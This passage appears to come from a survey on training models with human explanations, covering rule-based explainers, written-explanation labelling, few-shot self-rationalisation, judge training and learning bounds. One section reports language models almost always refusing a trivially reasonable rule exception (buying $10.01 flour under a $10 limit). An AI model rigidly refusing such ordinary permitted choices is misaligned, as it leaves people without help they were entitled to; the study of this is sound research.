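Here *n* is the number of matching training examples, *K* is the number of classes, and β controls the strength of the pull. SELOR learns β during training. With two classes and β set to 1 for illustration, a rule that is right 90% of the time gets these values:

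| Matching examples | Examples with the rule's label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to count | 1 / 2 = 0.50 |
| 10 | 9 | (9 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 900 | (900 + 1) / (1,000 + 2) = 0.90 |

Four atoms drawn from 5,000 words can form trillions of rules, too many to count matches for them all, so Lee and colleagues counted matches for 10,000 sampled rules of each length and trained the estimator to predict *p̂* and *n* for the others. They sampled only rules with at least 200 matches, so the estimator extrapolates the confidence of rarer rules.

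SELOR predicted through rules with little loss of accuracy. Its average F1 across restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, clickbait headlines and income records was 83.3, the same as that of the original networks.

### What "human precision" measured

Lee and colleagues called agreement "human precision" and measured it in two ways. One was a guessing test in which three native English speakers saw only an explanation, such as "awesome, tasty", and chose the label it suggested. Measured against their guesses, the model's predictions had an average F1 of 73 for SELOR's rules and 54 for SENN, a network that explains its predictions with a weighted list of features. The score for SELOR's rules rose from 53 in the lowest band of model confidence to 90 in the highest, so high-confidence rules tended to suggest the predicted label to people.

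The larger study asked nine native speakers to judge explanations for 50 Yelp reviews and 50 income records. They saw five explanations for each, all as plain lists of features, and marked which ones were good reasons for the prediction and which was best:

| Method | Reviews, good (%) | Reviews, best (%) | Income records, good (%) | Income records, best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELOR | 94.4 | 46.7 | 90.7 | 65.1 |
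| LIME | 89.8 | 34.2 | 42.7 | 1.3 |
| Anchor | 84.4 | 18.0 | 52.7 | 13.8 |
| RCN | 64.0 | 2.0 | 60.9 | 10.2 |
| SENN | 34.4 | 2.4 | 46.0 | 9.6 |

Anchor searches for a small set of features that keeps a prediction fixed, and RCN chooses from ready-made rules. SELOR did best throughout, but its lead over LIME on reviews is modest. The standard for a "good" explanation was also lenient, because it allowed irrelevant words, so "amazing, are" counted as good. In a separate test on SELOR alone, the share of good explanations rose from 80% with one atom to 96% with up to four, perhaps partly because a longer list is more likely to include a sensible word.

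Ratings also varied widely on the income records. One participant rated 2% of LIME's explanations as good, while two others rated 88% as good. LIME and Anchor explained the original network, not SELOR, so they would have lost points for faithfully showing any odd features that network used. The study therefore compares whole systems and doesn't isolate the quality of the explanation methods.

### When the data support a bad rule

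SELOR assumes that a rule which holds across the training data will usually make sense to people. Checking rules against the data removes accidental patterns. For example, "is ⇒ positive" gets low confidence because "is" occurs in both positive and negative reviews. But the check can't remove a pattern that holds in the data but is irrelevant, such as the link between "horror" and low ratings.

Suppose that 1,000 training reviews contain "horror" and 70% of them are negative. With β at 1 again, the rule "horror ⇒ negative" has a confidence of 701/1,002, or 0.70, and more data of the same kind would not lower it. If "lacks AND cohesion" matches only one training review, which is negative, its confidence is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 0.67, so SELOR would choose "horror". With two matching reviews, both negative, its confidence would be 0.75 and SELOR would choose it, the better reason. The real estimator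 might give the rare rule a higher confidence by generalising from similar rules, but only if "cohesion" is among the 5,000 candidate words.

The assumption therefore works when the words that people would cite are also the best predictors, as they often are in restaurant reviews. Lee and colleagues found an exception even there, with "vegas" appearing in the explanations for 169 of 20,000 Yelp reviews. They removed the word from the candidates, which takes effect immediately without retraining, and looked at the same reviews again.

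Accuracy on these reviews rose from 89.9% to 90.5%, which is one more correct answer. For a negative review of a celebrity chef's restaurant, the explanation changed from "vegas, locations, bobby" to "tasteless, bobby, locations", and the prediction changed from positive to negative. The new prediction is correct, though two of the three words are still poor reasons for it. For a short positive review ending "Oh Vegas...", the explanation became "putting, remember" and the prediction became wrong. In some other reviews, the generator switched from "vegas" to "las".

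### Where human judgements of rules could enter

After the "vegas" experiment, Lee and colleagues suggest penalising a doubtful word instead of banning it. Their formula already has a place for this, because the human prior has a hard and a soft part:

*p*(*b* | α) = *p*<sub>hard</sub>(*b* | α) · *p*<sub>soft</sub>(*b* | α), with *p*<sub>soft</sub>(*b* | α) ∝ exp(−*L<sub>b</sub>*(α))

The hard part is zero for any rule of a forbidden form. The soft part shrinks as the penalty *L<sub>b</sub>* grows, and could express a preference for short rules, for example. Lee and colleagues define it but use no soft prior in their experiments. With one, the training loss for a generated rule and the correct label *y\** would be

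*L<sub>b</sub>*(α) − log *p*(*y\** | α)

(They print the first term with a minus sign, which would reward the rules that people dislike and is presumably a slip.)

Suppose people reject "horror" as a reason and the rule gets a penalty of 0.5. Its score falls from 0.70 to 0.70 · e<sup>−0.5</sup> ≈ 0.42, and "lacks AND cohesion", at 0.67, becomes the better choice. Unlike a ban, the penalty would still let the generator use "horror" when no better rule is available for a review.

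A few hundred verdicts might be enough to train a small model to estimate the penalty for other rules. This could work because SELOR represents each atom by the average representation of the training texts that contain it, so "horror" and "zombie" should have similar representations. The verdicts might also still apply after retraining, since explanations from five training runs on Yelp shared 90% of their atoms on average.

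The main obstacle is that the rules are very specific. "Awesome AND tasty", for example, covers only 0.37% of the inputs. SELOR can't form a general rule such as "a negation and a positive word ⇒ negative", so people would have to judge "not great" and "no good" separately. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose a richer logic as future work.

### Asking an expert about proposed rules

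Poon, Wang and Lang (2021), in *Combining Probabilistic Logic and Deep Learning for Self-Supervised Learning*, describe a system that does ask for verdicts on rules, though to save labels, not to improve explanations. It builds on probabilistic logic, in which rules have weights and may contradict each other. If *K* is the set of rules, *X* the texts and *Y* their unknown labels, then

*P*(*K*, *Y* | *X*) ∝ Π<sub>*v*</sub> exp(*w<sub>v</sub>* · *f<sub>v</sub>*(*X*, *Y*)) · Π<sub>*i*</sub> Ψ(*X<sub>i</sub>*, *Y<sub>i</sub>*)

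Here *f<sub>v</sub>* is 1 if rule *v* holds and 0 otherwise, *w<sub>v</sub>* is its weight, and Ψ is the neural network's probability for a label. A rule might be "the review contains 'good' and is positive". Its starting weight of 2.2 makes "positive" about nine times as likely as "negative" if nothing else affects the label. Training alternates between estimating the labels from the rules and the network together and adjusting both to fit those estimates. Rules can also connect examples, for instance by making two similar reviews likely to share a label.

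An extension called S4 starts with a few word rules and searches for more. It adds a word automatically when the network gives it much more attention in one class than in the other. When the labels of the texts containing a word are uncertain, an expert assigns the word to a class or rejects it.

On SST, with six starting words, asking an expert up to 20 questions raised accuracy from 76.2% to 81.4%. A network trained on all 6,920 labels reached 90.9%. With 20 starting words, the questions didn't help; accuracy was 85.1% without them and 84.4% with them. On IMDb, the questions made almost no difference.

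Poon and colleagues simulated the expert in these experiments. They trained a simple word-based classifier on the labelled data and treated its 100 highest-weighted words for each class as the ones an expert would approve. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton found "horror" among the largest weights of such a classifier on IMDb, so the simulated expert might well have approved it. Poon and colleagues use attention to filter out words that are common in one class without being a reason for the label. But attention shows what the network uses, which may itself be a shortcut. Their results show that a few correct answers about rules can replace many labels, but not whether answers from real people would make the model's reasons more acceptable.

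### Rules from written explanations

People can also write the rules, in ordinary language. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, asked annotators to label a sentence and explain the label. One task was to decide whether two people in a news sentence are married. An explanation might read "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2". Their system, BabbleLabble, uses it in four steps:

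1. A parser with 200 hand-written templates turns the explanation into several candidate labelling functions. Each function is a small program that returns "true", "false" or no answer for any sentence.
2. Filters discard functions that give the wrong label for the sentence being explained, that label everything alike, or that duplicate another function.
3. The remaining functions run on thousands of unlabelled sentences. A statistical model estimates how accurate each one is from how often it conflicts with others, and combines their answers into one probable label per sentence.
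4. An ordinary classifier trains on these labels.

For the marriage task, 30 explanations produced 156 candidates, of which only 10% matched what the annotator meant. After filtering, 19 were left and 84% of them were correct. Writing 30 explanations took about as long as giving 60 labels, but was worth far more on two of the three tasks. The scores are F1:

| Does the sentence show that... | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed for a similar score |
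|---|---|---|---|
| two people are married? | 50.1 | 15.9 | between 3,000 and 10,000 |
| a chemical causes a disease? | 42.3 | 32.6 | just over 1,000 |
| an enzyme acts on a protein? | 47.3 | 42.1 | about 150 |

The method took somewhat more human effort than writing 30 explanations. Hancock and colleagues designed the templates using 500 other explanations of marriage labels, and tuned every method on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples. For the disease task, someone translated existing programs into English instead of explaining labels from scratch.

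Exact parsing made little difference. Hancock and colleagues simulated a perfect parser by hand, and it raised average F1 only from 46.6 to 46.8. When they changed one element of a correctly parsed function, they could find a more accurate version 57% of the time. For example, one annotator wrote that "husband" occurs right before person 1. The function that checks this was right 13.6% of the time, while a function that checks for "husband" right before person 2 was right 66.2% of the time. Such changes can improve accuracy, but the rule that works best may not be the reason the person gave.

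Annotators tend to write narrow explanations that fit the example in front of them. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree*, give the example "the word price is directly preceded by fair", which misses both "a fair enough price" and "reasonable price". Their method, NExT, scores how nearly a sentence satisfies a rule. A small network rates how similar each phrase is to the keyword, and a position slightly outside the stated distance gets partial credit. If two conditions have scores *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, then

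*p*<sub>1</sub> AND *p*<sub>2</sub> = max(*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> − 1, 0)

so conditions that hold to degrees 0.9 and 0.8 give a match of 0.7. Each unlabelled sentence takes the label of its best-matching rule, and better matches count for more in training.

On TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, organisations and other entities, the written rules alone had an F1 of 23.3. A classifier trained on the sentences that the rules matched exactly reached 41.4, and NExT reached 45.6. With 170 explanations, NExT did about as well as a classifier trained on 2,500 labels, and giving a label with an explanation takes only about twice as long as giving a label alone. NExT's advantage was smaller on customer reviews. On laptop reviews, it scored 62.8 and the best competing method scored 62.1, a difference well within the variation between runs.

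*Teach me how to Label* (2021) translates explanations into labelling functions using a text-to-text transformer, a network that converts one piece of text into another. It points out that an accurate parser would let people write explanations more loosely and include more information in them. Language models that can write code from plain instructions should make the translation even easier.

Better parsing would still not make the final classifier give human reasons, because the explanations in BabbleLabble determine the training labels, and the classifier can use any features that help predict those labels. On the disease task, two of its highest-weighted features were the phrases "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of", although none of those words appeared in the explanations. A person might accept the first as a reason, but the second is more doubtful. Hancock and colleagues also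 labelled the test sentences with the combined functions alone, which would let a user trace each prediction to rules that people had written. This gave an average F1 of 42.3, compared with 46.6 for the classifier.

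## Teaching language models to write reasons from a few human examples

BabbleLabble only turns written reasons into training labels, but a language model can learn to write reasons itself. Free text is harder to supervise than highlights because there are no marked and unmarked words to compare the output with. For the sentence pair about the blond child, "a blond child does not have brown hair" and "the two colours exclude each other" are both good reasons, but they share almost no words. A pretrained model also writes fluent explanations before anyone shows it an example, so fluency after training doesn't prove that the examples taught it anything.

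Automatically comparing a model's reason with a human-written one is a poor way to judge its quality. *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) cites a test of ten such measures. The best was BERTScore, which matches words by their BERT representations instead of their spelling, but it correlated only weakly with human ratings. Researchers therefore ask people to rate the reasons, or train another model to predict the ratings.

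### Learning from 48 examples

In self-rationalisation, one model produces a label and a free-text reason for it together. Earlier systems needed many human-written explanations for every new task. Marasović and colleagues tried using 48 explanations for each of four tasks: labelling e-SNLI sentence pairs, answering commonsense questions, picking the more nonsensical of two sentences, and deciding whether a post is offensive.

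They fine-tuned T5, a text-to-text network, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training on question answering. In the format that worked best overall, the input contains the question "what is this?" and a tag for each part of the example, such as "premise" or "hypothesis". The output is the label, the word "because" and the reason. Removing the tags lowered the smallest UnifiedQA model's accuracy on e-SNLI from 75.0% to 40.7%.

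To measure agreement, the researchers used explanations only from examples that the model had labelled correctly. On most tasks, raters first had to pick the correct label themselves. They then judged whether a human explanation and a generated one each justified the label, with "yes" worth 100 points, "weak yes" 67, "weak no" 33 and "no" 0. Three people rated each explanation. GPT-3, the largest model, was given 28 to 45 examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned.

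| Task | Smallest model (0.2 billion parameters) | Largest fine-tuned model (3 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 16.7 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Commonsense questions | 25.5 | 34.2 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| Nonsensical sentences | 13.8 | 33.4 | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| Offensive posts | 58.0 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| Average | 28.5 | 43.4 | 50.6 | 76.3 |

GPT-3's reasons scored about 26 points below those that people wrote. That gap is out of date because the models are several generations old, but two findings still matter. GPT-3 wrote better reasons than the 3-billion-parameter models on all four tasks, even though it was less accurate on three of them. And scores on the task about offensive posts were high largely because every inoffensive post in the training data had the same explanation, "This post does not imply anything offensive", which the models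 learned to repeat. On the offensive posts, GPT-3 scored 52.6 and people 64.9.

*ZARA* (2023) warns that rating explanations only for examples the model labelled correctly may also make the explanations look better than they are. A user would see the explanations for wrong answers too.

### More examples and unfamiliar data

Marasović and colleagues tested each model on the task it was trained on. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested models on 19 datasets not used in fine-tuning. Nine contain sentence pairs, six contain claims to check against evidence, and four contain summaries to check against the original article.

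They fine-tuned T5-Large and OLMo-7B because the pretraining data for both models are public, which made it easier to check that the models had not already seen the test data. The training examples came either from e-SNLI, where people wrote the explanations, or from e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset where GPT-3 wrote them. The number of examples per class ranged from 1 to 128 for T5 and from 4 to 128 for OLMo, doubling at each step, so the largest of these small training sets had 384 examples. They also trained two more models of each type, each on a whole dataset.

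Yang and colleagues chose the examples in five ways. The first was random selection. The second picked ambiguous examples, for which the model's confidence before fine-tuning was in the middle of its range. The third, FastVote-*k*, looked for a diverse and representative set. The fourth and fifth repeated the second and third after removing examples with poor explanations, which were identified by a model trained on human judgements to predict whether people would find an explanation acceptable.

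The choice of method made little difference to label accuracy. T5 trained on e-FEVER levelled off after two examples per class. OLMo started low and improved almost steadily, and with 128 random e-FEVER examples per class it nearly matched the model trained on the whole dataset. The source of the examples mattered more. With 128 filtered examples per class, OLMo had an average F1 of 63.2 after training on e-FEVER and 55.7 after training on e-SNLI. This doesn't show that GPT-3's reasons in e-FEVER are better for training than the human ones in e-SNLI, because the two datasets also differ in their texts and labels.

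People rated explanations from 13 of the models on three of the datasets, on the same four-point scale, here from 0 to 1. Again, they saw only explanations of correct predictions. Yang and colleagues then checked four automatic scores against these ratings. The best was Acceptability, which comes from a larger version of the filter model. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the runner-up. They used it to score explanations on all 19 datasets. In this table, the small sets are all filtered FastVote-*k* selections:

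| Model and source | Examples per class in the small set | Human rating, small set | Human rating, whole dataset | Acceptability, small set | Acceptability, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI | 64 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| T5, e-FEVER | 128 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| OLMo, e-SNLI | 128 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| OLMo, e-FEVER | 128 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

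Training on more examples improved the human ratings little or not at all. OLMo already scored 0.63 with 16 examples per class from e-FEVER. Training it on all of e-SNLI made its explanations much worse, perhaps because it lost some of what it had learned in pretraining. For example, it correctly classified a text as supporting the claim that Guns N' Roses is an American hard rock band, but its explanation was "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard."

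Smaller differences in the ratings mean little. Three of the models gave the same explanation for one sentence pair, and different groups of raters scored it 0.22, 0.78 and 0.89. The raters could also be lenient, giving full marks to an explanation that only repeated the claim it was supposed to justify, although "too trivial" was their most common complaint overall. The filter raised T5's rating from 0.62 to 0.68 with 64 e-SNLI examples per class, but with 128 from e-FEVER, random selection did slightly better than the filter.

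Yang and colleagues also found that models with more accurate labels tended to have higher Acceptability scores. This is partly because they computed Acceptability using the correct label, so a good explanation for a prediction of "contradiction" scores badly if the correct label is "neutral".

### Training newer models on human reasons

Fifty explanations can noticeably change what a larger model decides. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked people and language models whether to break a rule in everyday situations. In one, a friend who wants flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. About 92% of people would buy it, while the models nearly always refused.

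DiSorbo and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's answers to one scenario at a time, either as a bare "yes" or "no" or with the explanation. GPT-4o learned from 50 explanations per scenario and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 303. Both had 303 answers in the yes/no version. The figures are the average distance from people's refusal rates, in percentage points:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
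| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes/no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that explanations were critical, which holds for GPT-4o but not for Gemini, where answers without explanations did slightly better. Gemini also matched people's decisions more closely on new scenarios than on those it had trained on, which is odd if it had learned the particular reasons people gave. It might simply have become more willing to make exceptions, although they tested and rejected that explanation. They measured decisions and did not ask people to rate the models' reasons.

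Human reasons can also improve models that judge other models' answers. Such a judge compares two answers, writes a critique and picks the better one. With only two options, it can easily be right for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that strong models gave flawed critiques in roughly a quarter to a third of the cases where they picked correctly. Their remedy uses this reward in training:

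*R* = 0 if the pick is wrong

*R* = 1 + λ · *m* if the pick is right

Here *m* is 1 if the critique makes enough of the same main points as a human critique and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Only some examples have a human critique. Leaving out the bonus for the rest worked worse than using no critiques at all, probably because it made the rewards inconsistent. So Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the bonus and kept updating it as the judge changed. In their main comparison, this worked almost as well as having human critiques for every example.

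The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy over seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The results table lists 64.8%, which is not the average of the seven scores beside it.) The critiques also matched human ones more often, though a language model did the matching and people did not rate the results.

Researchers can train a model on people's reactions to explanations instead of on reasons that people write. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, showed volunteers a post with hints such as "Look for informal emotive language" and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. They trained a small network on 21,263 of these decisions to predict how people would respond to a given text and hint. They then rewarded the model Qwen 3.6 for hints that the network predicted would lead people to the right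 answer.

In a new experiment with 693 people, these hints led to an estimated accuracy of 63.7%. Hints trained on an AI judge's preferences led to 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Replacing the human decisions with simulated ones gave 55.1%, so the human data helped. Whether the hints gave people better reasons is less clear. For the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous", a hint about "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests an AI author, while one about "informal emotive language" suggests a person. The training may have taught the model to convey its own verdict through such wording.

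This experiment had no human preference data, but there is reason to expect that the explanations people like differ from the ones that help them. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) finds that correctness, plausibility and completeness strongly influence which explanation people choose, and a plausible explanation can still lead to a wrong decision.

Some systems use human input even less directly. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026), people label a validation set, and researchers adjust the prompts of AI judges to fit those labels. They then use the judges' scores to train the model that explains recommendations.

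### Format or choice of reasons

A few examples teach a model the output format, among other things. OLMo had to put its label and explanation into named fields, and Yang and colleagues counted both as missing if the fields were absent. They attribute some of OLMo's poor initial performance to this. T5 had already learned a similar format from earlier training on sentence pairs, and its initial performance was close to its final level.

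Example reasons written by people often have no clear advantage over those written by a language model, which suggests that the choice of reasons is not the main thing a model learns from them. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), Claude models generally labelled more accurately when the example reasons in their prompts came from a language model. The smallest, Claude 3 Haiku, did better with human reasons when it had three examples (an F1 of 0.49 against 0.33) and slightly worse when it had ten (0.52 against 0.55). Human reasons can also be too short to learn from. *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on data with engineers' terse justifications lowered performance on some tasks, so a language model expanded the justifications before fine-tuning. Both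 results are about task performance, and a person might still prefer the human reasons.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating the two in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, though they use a large set of human reasons. They also train judges, and they break each expert's written reason into separate points. In one example, an expert comparing two sets of advertisements made four points, including that one set left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 found three of the four, scoring 75%. The smaller o3-mini picked the same winner but scored 0% because it praised the emoji and layout instead.

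During training, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied a score for matching the expert's points by 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one. Rewarding the points alone failed, because the judge's picks stopped following from its own reasons. The figures are the average share of human points that the judge found:

| Training | Same kind of data | Creative writing, not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
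| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Correct picks only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Correct picks and human reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The form of the reasons changed far more than this. Before training, 18% of the judge's reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other. That share was 62% after training on picks alone and almost zero after training on both picks and human reasons. Adding human reasons also raised the larger of two judges' average accuracy from 80.3% with picks alone to 84.6%.

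The judge learned to give specific, comparative reasons, but on creative writing it found only 1.4 points more of what people had noticed than it did before training. It found 8.5 points more than a judge trained on picks alone, so the main benefit of training on human reasons there was preventing a loss. A different group of annotators wrote the creative-writing reasons, and some of the shortfall may be because the two groups disagreed about what matters.

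## How much human supervision is needed

A few dozen annotated examples can teach an extractor roughly what people would mark. Making a predictor more accurate has usually taken hundreds or thousands of examples. For accuracy on new kinds of data, the results are too noisy to give a number. Researchers often report the number of annotated examples as a share of the training set, which hides how much the absolute numbers differ. Half a percent of SST is 35 sentences, a quarter of Movie Reviews is 400 reviews, and a quarter of FEVER is about 24,500 claims.

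### Agreement

Chan and colleagues trained UNIREX on SST with human marks for between 0.5% and 100% of the 6,920 training sentences. With 35 marked sentences, both versions of the trained extractor reached an AUPRC of about 75 on a scale of 0 to 100. Random scores get 45, and the better version got 86 with every sentence marked. Marking 35 sentences therefore gave about three-quarters of the improvement over random scores that marking all of them gave. Results were similar on the commonsense questions of CoS-E, where 0.5% is 44 questions.

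The extractor starts from a pretrained language model, so it doesn't have to learn from the 35 marked sentences that "dull" and "tedious" are alike. UNIREX also repeats marked examples, so each of the 35 appears about 200 times in one pass through the unmarked sentences. More marks did little for the version that explains predictions with integrated gradients. At every budget, its agreement with human judgement was lower than that of the same formula with no human marks.

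For long film reviews, Pruthi and colleagues found that training the classifier's attention to match the marks worked best with fewer than about 100 marked reviews, because this adds no new parameters. With more than 100, their tagger did better. For propaganda, the tagger did better regardless of the number of marked examples. Having many labels helped most when there were few marks, and the tagger benefited less from sharing BERT with the classifier as the number of marks grew.

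A hundred reviews is 0.4% of the 25,000 labelled reviews, but each is over 600 words long, so annotating them takes far more work than annotating 35 sentences.

Harder tasks can need much more supervision. With 10% of the marks, Yeo and colleagues came close to matching full annotation on FEVER, but not on BoolQ. That 10% is about 9,800 claims in FEVER and only 640 questions in BoolQ, so the number of examples may explain part of the difference.

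These budgets also leave out the marked examples that researchers use to tune their methods. Chan and colleagues chose their loss weights using a score that includes agreement with human marks on the development set, which has 872 sentences for SST. Pruthi and colleagues set aside 300 marked reviews for development, three times the number at which their tagger takes the lead. Someone with only 35 marked sentences would have to choose these settings without the extra examples.

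### Accuracy when the predictor reads only the rationale

If the predictor receives only the extracted sentences, a bad extractor lowers accuracy, and human marks can recover some of the loss. Paranjape and colleagues varied the share of examples with human marks on FEVER, MultiRC and Movie Reviews and found diminishing returns as that share grew.

The table converts the 25% in Paranjape and colleagues' main experiment into a number of examples for each of their five tasks. Extraction lowered accuracy, and the third column shows how much of that loss the marks recovered. The last column gives the score of a predictor they trained and tested on the human rationales.

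| Task | Examples in 25% | Lost accuracy recovered | Label score with 25% marked | Label score with human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 24,489 | 85% | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 6,007 | 91% | 66.4 | 76.6 |
| Evidence Inference | 1,990 | 7% | 46.7 | 71.7 |
| BoolQ | 1,591 | none (score fell) | 63.4 | 85.9 |
| Movie Reviews | 400 | 20% | 85.4 | 97.0 |

A quarter of the examples was enough to come close to full-text accuracy only on the two largest datasets, where a quarter is thousands of examples. This is a reason not to treat 25% as a general rule. It doesn't prove that the other tasks need thousands of examples too, because they had other problems, such as passages that contained no marked evidence.

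Even with diminishing returns, there can be more to gain from the marks. On MultiRC, the predictor scored ten points higher with human rationales than with the extractor's. Some of that difference may come from annotators knowing the answer when they chose the passages, but the extractor was evidently still missing useful evidence.

### How marks can stand in for labels

A predictor trained with an explanation penalty already reads the whole text, so it has lost no accuracy that marks could recover. Marks can still help by ruling out models. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) analyses this mathematically. Let *H* be a set of candidate models, and let φ be a loss that is zero when a model's explanation of an input is acceptable and may be positive otherwise. *H*<sub>τ</sub> is the set of models in *H* whose average explanation loss on new inputs is at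 most τ.

Suppose people have labelled *n* examples and provided explanation constraints for *k* examples. Training picks the model *h* with the fewest label errors among those whose average explanation loss on the *k* examples is at most τ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err(*h*) ≤ err(*h\**<sub>τ−ε</sub>) + 2*R<sub>n</sub>*(*H*<sub>τ+ε</sub>) + 2√( ln(4/δ) / 2*n* )

ε = 2*R<sub>k</sub>*(*G*) + √( ln(4/δ) / 2*k* )

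Here err is the error rate on new data, and *h\**<sub>τ−ε</sub> is the most accurate model in *H*<sub>τ−ε</sub>. *R<sub>n</sub>* is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit *n* random labels. A set that can fit any labels has high complexity and needs many labels before its training accuracy is a reliable guide to its accuracy on new data. *G* is the set of explanation losses that the candidate models produce, and ε allows for people having checked only *k* examples.

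Without constraints, the bound has *R<sub>n</sub>*(*H*) in place of *R<sub>n</sub>*(*H*<sub>τ+ε</sub>), and it compares *h* with the best model in all of *H*. The constraints shrink the set of candidates, which lowers the complexity term, but they may also exclude the most accurate model, for example if the annotators skipped evidence that it uses.

More annotation lowers ε, with diminishing returns. If φ lies between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.05, the second term of ε is 0.25 for 35 examples, 0.08 for 346 and 0.02 for 6,920. The constraints help less as the number of labels grows, because the complexity terms then shrink towards zero even without constraints. Pukdee and colleagues therefore expect explanations to help mainly when labels are scarce.

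A linear model shows how large the benefit could be. Its output is the sum of the input features multiplied by weights *w*, so its gradient is *w* at every input. Suppose people know the direction of the ideal weights to within an angle τ. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in *d* dimensions and the length of *w* is at most *B*, then

*R<sub>n</sub>*(*H*<sub>τ</sub>) ≤ (*B* / √*n*) · ( *p* sin τ + (1 − *p*)/2 )

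with *p* = erf( √(*d*/2) · sin τ ), where erf is the standard error function. The usual bound without constraints is *B*/√*n*, so the expression in the last pair of brackets is the saving. With 100 features it works out as follows:

| What people know about the direction | Complexity bound, relative to no constraint | Increase in labels with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | – |
| Within 30° | 0.50 | 4 times |
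| Within 10° | 0.20 | 25 times |

The last column follows from the √*n* in the bound, since halving the bound with labels alone takes four times as many labels. Ross and colleagues saw this kind of saving, roughly hundredfold, on their artificial images.

Human marks are less informative than this example assumes. Someone who highlights "lacks cohesion" indicates that those words should matter, and perhaps that "horror" should not, but doesn't specify an angle. Networks are also harder to constrain. For a network with one hidden layer of *m* units whose output weights add up to at most *B* in absolute value, Pukdee and colleagues improve on the standard bound only if the gradient is within 2*B*/3*m* of the desired gradient, so the constraint has to be more precise when there are more units.

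#### Checking constraints on unlabelled data

A constraint that is a general rule, such as "ignore the names of groups", needs no further annotation once someone has written it down. A program can check it on any unlabelled text, so *k* can be very large with almost no extra human effort. This is one advantage of word lists over marks on individual sentences.

If there were no pattern in how people mark sentences, a model could satisfy every mark and still explain new sentences badly. Pukdee and colleagues therefore have to assume that some learnable function describes which explanations people would accept. A more complicated function takes more marks to learn.

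The training method also uses unlabelled data and alternates between two models. One stays close to the current predictions on unlabelled data while satisfying the constraints, and the other learns from the true labels and the first model's predictions. The tests on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews used 150 examples with constraints and 500 unlabelled ones. The constraints came from simple expert rules, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. Averaged over 40 runs, the method was more accurate than the alternatives for most of the numbers of labels tested. In a separate test on artificial data, ordinary self-training, which uses unlabelled data but no explanations, performed as well once there were enough labels.

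### Accuracy on other kinds of data

The bound assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. As the theory would suggest for a pretrained model with 6,920 labels, there was no significant benefit on SST itself. For other kinds of review, Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of marked sentences, with an absolute-error penalty on gradient times input.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on long film reviews, as the mean and standard deviation over three random seeds. The last two columns are for sentences chosen using a classifier trained only on labels. "Low attributions" means the sentences whose highest attribution scores are lowest on average, and "low confidence" means those where the classifier gives the correct label the lowest probability.

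| Share marked | Sentences | Random choice | Low attributions | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | same | same |
| 5% | 346 | 92.4 ± 2.5 | 96.5 ± 1.5 | 93.2 ± 1.3 |
| 15% | 1,038 | 86.2 ± 2.9 | 95.3 ± 1.3 | 83.7 ± 14.0 |
| 50% | 3,460 | 89.8 ± 5.7 | 93.5 ± 0.9 | 76.7 ± 19.1 |
| 100% | 6,920 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | same | same |

Taken at face value, the results mean that supervising 346 well-chosen sentences (5%) works as well as supervising all 6,920, and that supervising 1,038 random ones (15%) is worse than supervising none. Joshi and colleagues call it counterintuitive that 5% does better than 15% and 50%.

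Chance could explain much of this. Dividing each standard deviation by √3 gives a rough standard error for the average. The drop from no marks to 15% random marks is 3.6 points, with a standard error of 4.3. Marking 346 chosen sentences beats marking everything by one point, or two reviews in a test set of 200. Even the 5.7-point gain from marking everything is uncertain on this dataset. Its standard error is 4.0, mainly because the classifiers trained without marks varied so much.

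One failed training run can also distort an average of three. With half the sentences chosen by low confidence, accuracy on product reviews was 78.8% with a standard deviation of 20.7. Two runs at about 91% and one at 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, would give those figures.

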